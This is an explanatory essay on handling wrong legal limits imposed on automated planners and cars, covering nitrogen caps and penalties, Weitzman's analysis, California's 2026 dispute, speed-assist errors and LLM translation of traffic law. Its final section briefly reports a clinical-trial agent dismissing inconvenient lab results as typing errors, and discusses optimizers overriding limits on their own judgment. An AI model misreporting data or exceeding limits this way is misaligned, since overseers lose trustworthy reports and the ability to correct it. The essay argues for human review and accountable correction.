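Abandoning the task also resolves only conflicts between a goal and a rule, not conflicts between two rules. If the car behind the lorry abandons its journey, it is still in the lane, obstructing traffic. An agent that stops halfway through a bank transfer may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other. In such cases, the developer has to specify a safe way to stop, and the agent has to check before it starts that it can finish lawfully.

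## When the limit itself is wrong

The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that the limit is correct. It can also be wrong, in four ways:

- The law sets a poor value, which is too strict or too loose everywhere.
- The value is sound on average but doesn't suit a particular place or season.
- The developer translates the rule into software incorrectly.
- The data behind the limit are out of date, or the software misreads them.

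The table applies one example of each to the wheat field, which has a legal cap of 180 kg per hectare. The penalty is €2 per excess kilogram. This is more than the shadow price of €1.24, so the planner normally keeps to 180 kg.

| Error | Example | Right amount | Enforced limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor value | Harm to the river justifies a cap of 150 kg | 150 kg | 180 kg | 180 kg |
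| Poor fit | This field's clay soil could safely take 200 kg | 200 kg | 180 kg | 180 kg |
| Wrong translation | The developer enters 180 pounds per acre | 180 kg | 202 kg | 202 kg |
| Stale data | The map still shows an abolished protection zone with a cap of 120 kg | 180 kg | 120 kg | 156 kg |

A penalty heavy enough to hold the planner to a correct limit usually holds it to a mistaken one too, so the first three errors have the same effect under both treatments. The stale map is different because the shadow price at 120 kg is €3.16, which exceeds the €2 penalty. The planner with the penalty therefore goes up to 156 kg, which cuts the farm's loss from €132 a hectare to about €38.

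However, that planner exceeds the limit because nitrogen is profitable, not because it has detected the error, and it would do the same if the protection zone still existed. A penalty also helps only with mistakes that make a limit too strict. If someone types 810 instead of 180, both versions spread 219 kg.

### Charges and caps when the regulator is unsure

Legislators may set a poor limit because they don't know how much farms gain from nitrogen. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) shows when a regulator with this kind of uncertainty should use a charge instead of a cap. With full knowledge, either can produce the same result.

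Suppose 180 kg is the best cap on average, so that at that level one more kilogram does €1.24 of harm and is expected to gain the farm the same amount. The equivalent charge is €1.24 on every kilogram, starting with the first. After the regulator chooses, the gain from an extra kilogram turns out to be €1 higher or €1 lower than expected, with equal probability.

Under the cap, the farm spreads 180 kg in either year. Under the charge, it spreads 211 kg in the good year and 149 kg in the bad one. The extra 31 kg in the good year earns the farm €54 a hectare before the charge. If each further kilogram does 1 cent more harm than the one before, the extra nitrogen does €44 of harm, and the charge is better by about €11. If each does 10 cents more, the harm is €88, and the cap is better by about €33. Both differences are the same in the bad year.

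In general, the charge beats the cap by

*s*²(*c* − *b*) / (2*c*²)

where *c* is the rate at which the gain per kilogram falls (0.032 for the wheat field), *b* is the rate at which the harm per kilogram rises, and *s* is the standard deviation of the unknown shift, here €1. The charge wins when *c* is larger than *b*. The formula treats both rates as constant, which is only an approximation. With *b* at 0.10, the harm per kilogram would fall below zero at about 168 kg. If it stops at zero instead, the cap's average advantage shrinks from €33 to about €24.

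Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison unless it is linked to uncertainty about profit. Suppose wet springs wash nitrogen out of the soil, so that the crop needs more when more reaches the river. A farm that pays a fixed charge then applies the most nitrogen when it does the most harm. With a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of €1 in both harm and profit, this reduces the charge's advantage by about €16 a hectare, from €11 to a €5 disadvantage.

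If ten farms drain into one river and their shifts are independent, the highs and lows largely cancel out in the water, and the charge beats the cap by about €11 a hectare even with *b* at 0.10. But a rise in the price of wheat shifts all ten farms in the same direction, which restores the case for the cap. Farms that share a planner could also share its forecasting errors, with the same effect.

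Weitzman thought charges could go disastrously wrong more often than caps. In the wheat field, a charge can never beat the cap by more than about €16 a hectare, but the cap's advantage over the charge grows without limit as *b* increases. Caps therefore suit harms with a sharp threshold, such as pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming once it passes a certain level.

Unlike a penalty above a threshold, Weitzman's charge applies to every kilogram. At 180 kg, the farm pays about €223 a hectare under the charge and nothing under the penalty. In the bad year, a €1.24 penalty on the excess would leave the farm at 180 kg, since it would have no reason to go lower.

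*On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* argues that Weitzman's case for caps holds only if the state must charge a fixed rate even when the harm per unit changes. Suppose the charge is €1.24 at 180 kg and rises by 10 cents with each kilogram, in line with the harm. The farm then spreads 188 kg in the good year and 172 kg in the bad one, and society gains nearly €4 a hectare compared with the cap. Weitzman deliberately left out such schedules because simple signals are easier to understand. That reason is weaker for software, which can follow a rising charge as easily as a flat one.

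### A cap that yields at a stated price

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) combines limits with charges. Firms need licences for their pollution, but they can exceed them by paying a fixed charge for each extra unit. The charge caps the cost of complying.

Suppose the wheat farm may exceed 180 kg by paying €2 for each extra kilogram. In an average year it stays at the cap. In the good year, the first extra kilogram gains €2.24, so the farm exceeds the cap by 7.5 kg. If the harm per kilogram rises by 10 cents with each kilogram, this is almost exactly the right amount. But if the good year raises the gain per kilogram by €2 instead of €1, the farm goes to 219 kg when it should stop at 195 kg.

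A charge with more steps would follow the harm more closely. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) found that under particular conditions the best number of steps is infinite, which gives a charge that rises in a straight line. But firms with different emissions would then pay different rates for their last unit, so cutting pollution would cost more in total.

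A planner behaves the same way under a €2 ceiling price as under a €2 penalty on the excess. With a ceiling price, the legislature sets the amount, the farm pays it, and the excess is lawful. A developer who adds a €2 penalty to an ordinary cap gives the farm the same flexibility without anyone's permission, and no money is paid.

### California's dispute over nitrogen

In 2026, Californians argued over whether to cap fertilizer or regulate it more flexibly. Assembly Bill 2447 would have required regional water boards to set numerical limits on fertilizer use and nitrogen discharge by 2028. The bill would also have required that, by 2030, farmland no longer cause or contribute to nitrate above the legal maximum in drinking-water sources. According to CalMatters' *AB 2447* (2026), it passed its first committee 5–2 in April but stalled in the appropriations process in May.

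Supporters argued that the flexible approach had already been tried for long enough. NRDC's *AB 2447 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the environmental group that sponsored the bill, notes that a 1988 state report recommended exploring fertilizer limits. California instead set up a programme that has focused on education, technical help and data collection for more than two decades.

Farming groups replied that the bill would replace an adaptive system with "rigid mandates". The Assembly Committee on Environmental Safety and Toxic Materials' *AB 2447* (2026) also records their argument that in some areas the water problems would last more than a hundred years even if farmers stopped using fertilizer. This is a good reason not to judge a new limit by next year's well tests, but it does not justify delay, as the committee's analysis recognizes, because nitrate that leaches now will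 also last for decades. The bill was also less rigid than its opponents suggested, since it allowed interim limits that varied by region, credits for sustainable practices, and simpler procedures for small, diversified farms.

The Second Statewide Agricultural Expert Panel (2026), convened by the state water board, recommended against requiring limits statewide. Its June 12 report left regional boards free to choose between a "limit", which they can enforce, and a "target", which leads only to follow-up such as education or extra monitoring. According to figures the panel cites, farms in the Central Valley should leave no more than 31 pounds of surplus nitrogen per acre each year to protect groundwater. On the Central Coast, where more rain reaches the groundwater, the figure is 50 pounds. A common limit of 40 pounds would therefore be too loose for the Central Valley and too strict for the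 Central Coast.

The panel also doubted the value of capping synthetic fertilizer alone, because compost, organic fertilizer and irrigation water add nitrogen too. It preferred to measure the surplus, which is the nitrogen from all these sources minus the nitrogen removed in the harvest. Suppose two fields each receive 150 pounds of nitrogen per acre from synthetic fertilizer. The first gets another 60 pounds from irrigation water and its crop removes 120, leaving a surplus of 90. The second gets 10 pounds from the water and its crop removes 140, leaving 20. A planner with a fertilizer cap of 150 pounds would treat the two fields alike.

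The panel recommended enforcing the limit as a three-year rolling average, to allow for pests, floods and bad markets. If the limit is 50 pounds and a field has surpluses of 20 and 90 pounds in the first two years, the planner has 40 pounds left for the third. Holding the planner to 50 pounds every year would be stricter than the rule.

The panel's advice on where to start is harder to apply to an optimizer. The panel suggested that if the Central Coast uses enforceable limits, it should start at 500 pounds, which at least 80% of growers can already meet, and treat stricter values as targets. But 500 pounds is ten times the amount that would protect the groundwater. Growers would get advice and education to help them go lower, whereas a planner given only the enforced limit would treat a surplus of 499 pounds as acceptable. The developer could enforce the 500-pound limit and add a penalty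 that starts at 50 pounds.

Even the surplus is uncertain, since *Same Farms, Different Answers* (Kerlin, 2026) reports that estimates for the same farms can differ. The Central Valley uses five datasets, while most of the United States relies on one or two. The expert panel expected many reporting mistakes in the first two or three years and advised against basing enforcement on audits during that time.

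Other decisions that year combined the two approaches. In June, a regional order for the Modesto area gave farms, dairies and cities time to reduce contamination while continuing to help rural households get drinking water, according to Hooker's *Water board order puts ag communities at center of nitrate cleanup*. In September, the state adopted new limits on dairy manure despite the industry's worries about cost. *California Adopts New Limits to Rein in Dairy Manure Pollution* (Rodas, 2026) covers both sides.

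A limit that is wrong only in some years may not need to change. Researchers at Purdue University have proposed insurance that would pay maize growers who apply the recommended amount of nitrogen when their crop earns less than usual. They tested the idea on data from more than 4,000 fields and 30 years of weather. AgriNews' *New tool could help farmers limit nitrate leaching* (2026) reports an average saving of 52 pounds of nitrogen per acre. Under the same arrangement, a planner could keep its enforced limit in a year when the limit is too strict, and the insurer would cover the farmer's loss.

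### Speed assistance and misread signs

The European Union has required speed assistance in all new vehicles since July 2024. Claims Journal's *Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey Shows* (2024) described the requirement shortly before it took effect. The system estimates the current limit from a camera and a stored map. Depending on the car, it warns the driver, pushes back through the accelerator pedal or restricts the speed. Drivers can override it and remain responsible for their speed. They can also switch it off, but it must turn back on each time they start the car.

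The override matters because these systems often get the limit wrong. Awan's *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (2026) reports on road tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation. IOTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance* gives the results for the worst-performing car, and Auto Express gives those for the best-performing, a BMW i5.

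| Car | Correct by distance driven | Correct where the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Worst | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The EU's approval test measures accuracy by distance, which hides errors at the places where the limit changes. Suppose a 100 km route has 50 changes, and the car keeps the old limit for 500 metres after ten of them. It is right for 95% of the distance but at only 80% of the changes. A speed filter also has to start braking before it reaches a lower limit, so it depends on detecting these changes early. Yan, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Experimental Study on the Performance of Motor Vehicles' Intelligent Speed Assist System*, tested a car that met the EU standard and found that it recognized signs later at higher speeds, when it would need more distance to slow down.

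Some causes of a wrong speed limit are mundane. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists snow, bent signs and signs attached to other vehicles. heise online's *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* describes systems that mistake a symbol on a lorry's tarpaulin for a speed limit. EVKX's *Intelligent Speed Assistance* also lists temporary limits at roadworks and old map data.

If the speed limit changed 20 times a day for a driverless car, the worst of these systems would get about five changes wrong and the best about two, with no driver to notice. One precaution is to use the lower of the camera's and the map's readings. If each reads too high at 5% of changes and too low at another 5%, and their errors are independent, the car would use too high a limit at only 0.25% of changes, but too low a limit at nearly 10%. Both sources could also miss the limit at new roadworks, if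 the map is out of date and a lorry hides the sign.

Thatcham warns that repeated errors may lead drivers to switch the system off, according to Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them*. Thatcham has suggested a minimum of 90% accuracy when the speed limit changes, which the BMW barely reaches. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, is introducing road tests of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries.

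### Driving at the limit in faster traffic

Some critics argue that obeying a speed limit can be dangerous even when the car reads it correctly. *Waymo's Highway Launch*, a November 2025 newsletter from The Road to Autonomy, objected to Waymo's maximum of 65 mph on freeways. It argued that if other traffic is going 70 to 75 mph, a car at 65 becomes an obstacle that others have to brake for or overtake, so matching their speed would be safer.

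David Solomon's 1964 study of more than 10,000 crash-involved vehicles on American rural highways found that crash rates were lowest near the average speed of traffic and rose steeply above and below it. This pattern, known as the Solomon curve, made slow driving look about as risky as fast driving.

Later researchers found two problems with the slow side of the curve. First, it included vehicles that were slowing down to turn, and their risk came at least partly from the turn. Second, Solomon's crash speeds were estimated after the crashes, and errors in those estimates can produce such a curve by themselves. Suppose 990 cars travel at 60 mph and ten at 45, and each has a 1% risk of crashing. If the police record a tenth of the 60 mph crashes as 45 mph, the slow cars appear to have a risk of about 11%. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Craig Kloeden and colleagues at the University of Adelaide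 reconstructed crash speeds more carefully. They found rising risk at speeds above the average, but no extra risk for slower cars.

The Solomon curve is weak evidence that a car at 65 mph should speed up to 75, although a large difference in speed can be dangerous, particularly in a fast lane. A crash at 75 would also involve a third more energy. A car that simply followed the traffic would let other drivers set its limit, but regulators can raise the limit if they find better evidence.

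### Translating traffic law automatically

Developers who convert traffic law into code by hand can make mistakes, and they have to revise the code whenever the law changes. Jian and colleagues tried to automate the work with a language model. Their system matches legal provisions to driving situations and writes out what a car must and must not do in each one. They tested it on 896 combinations of road and traffic features and scored the results from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with human-written requirements.

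| Method | What the car must do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Best other method that looks up the law | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Jian and colleagues' system | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The model alone did well on questions from driving-licence exams but poorly at working out which rules applied to a real scene. The full system is a large improvement, but its score doesn't measure legal accuracy. "Keep 50 metres behind" and "keep 100 metres behind" share three of their four words and would score 0.75, even though a car that followed the first could break the law. Another requirement with the same score might differ from the correct one only in style.

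Jian and colleagues also used the system to monitor 20 automated cars at a competition, in scenes designed to provoke violations. It flagged 17 of them for crossing lane markings illegally and more than half for failing to give way properly. Experts confirmed the results. Monitoring is a safer use of such a system than filtering, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time, while a false rule in a filter changes how the car drives.

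Legal experts could also check the translation before anyone relies on it. At half an hour each, the 310 provisions in Jian and colleagues' collection would take about 155 hours, or four working weeks, to check. That is little work compared with the harm of repeating one mistake across a fleet.

### Who may change a limit

An optimizer may be the first to have evidence that a limit is wrong, and it may have only seconds to act. Suppose a car doing 120 km/h on a motorway mistakes a symbol on a lorry for a 30 km/h sign. The car would travel another 670 metres if it waited 20 seconds for a human operator, and braking hard could cause a rear-end collision. If the map, the previous signs and the surrounding traffic all contradict the reading, the car should reject it.

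That car corrects its own data and still obeys the law. An optimizer that decides the law is mistaken has much more power, and would probably often be wrong. Suppose 2% of limits are mistaken, and the optimizer rejects 90% of those and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 limits, it would reject 18 mistaken ones and 49 sound ones, so nearly three quarters of its rejections would be errors. It also gains from rejecting limits that reduce its reward. The clinical-trial agent made this kind of self-serving judgment when it dismissed inconvenient laboratory results as typing errors.

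A variance is a regulator's advance permission to depart from a rule, such as the manure derogation to 220 kg per hectare. Variances are the best remedy for a limit that fits most places but not a particular site, because the applicant has to present evidence about the site and the regulator can attach conditions or an expiry date. However, they are slow, and operators rarely apply for a stricter limit. Discretion can also invite lobbying. Weitzman noted that charges set by an agency might be more flexible than caps set by a legislature, but more vulnerable to special interests.

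Where nobody can wait for a variance, a logged override lets a person exceed the limit immediately and records who did it, where and why. The records can reveal mistakes that no single driver or farmer could identify. If 40 of 50 drivers override the limit at the same bend, the map is probably wrong there, whereas a single driver who overrides it everywhere is more likely to be the problem. But somebody has to read the log, and people can override a correct limit just as easily as a wrong one.

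When the error is in code or shared data, the best remedy is for a named person to correct it and take responsibility for the change. That person can test the correction on past cases, apply it to every car or farm at once, and reverse it if necessary. A bad correction spreads just as quickly, so a second person should review each one, and it should run on a few machines first.

The update also has to come after the legal decision. The Central Coast's water board adopted enforceable nitrogen limits in 2021, but the state board later sent them back to be revised to match statewide requirements, according to the State Water Board's *Irrigated Lands Regulatory Program*. A developer who had removed the limits earlier because they seemed too strict would have preempted a decision that only the state board could make.

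Planners can help people find errors by reporting the shadow price of each limit. In the wheat example, the shadow price would be €3.16 a kilogram for the field with the abolished protection zone and €1.24 for similar fields, which is a good reason to check the map. A high shadow price doesn't prove that a limit is wrong, since a cap that protects a drinking-water well may be expensive and still correct. A limit that is too loose costs the farm little or nothing, so finding it requires measurements of the river or the groundwater.
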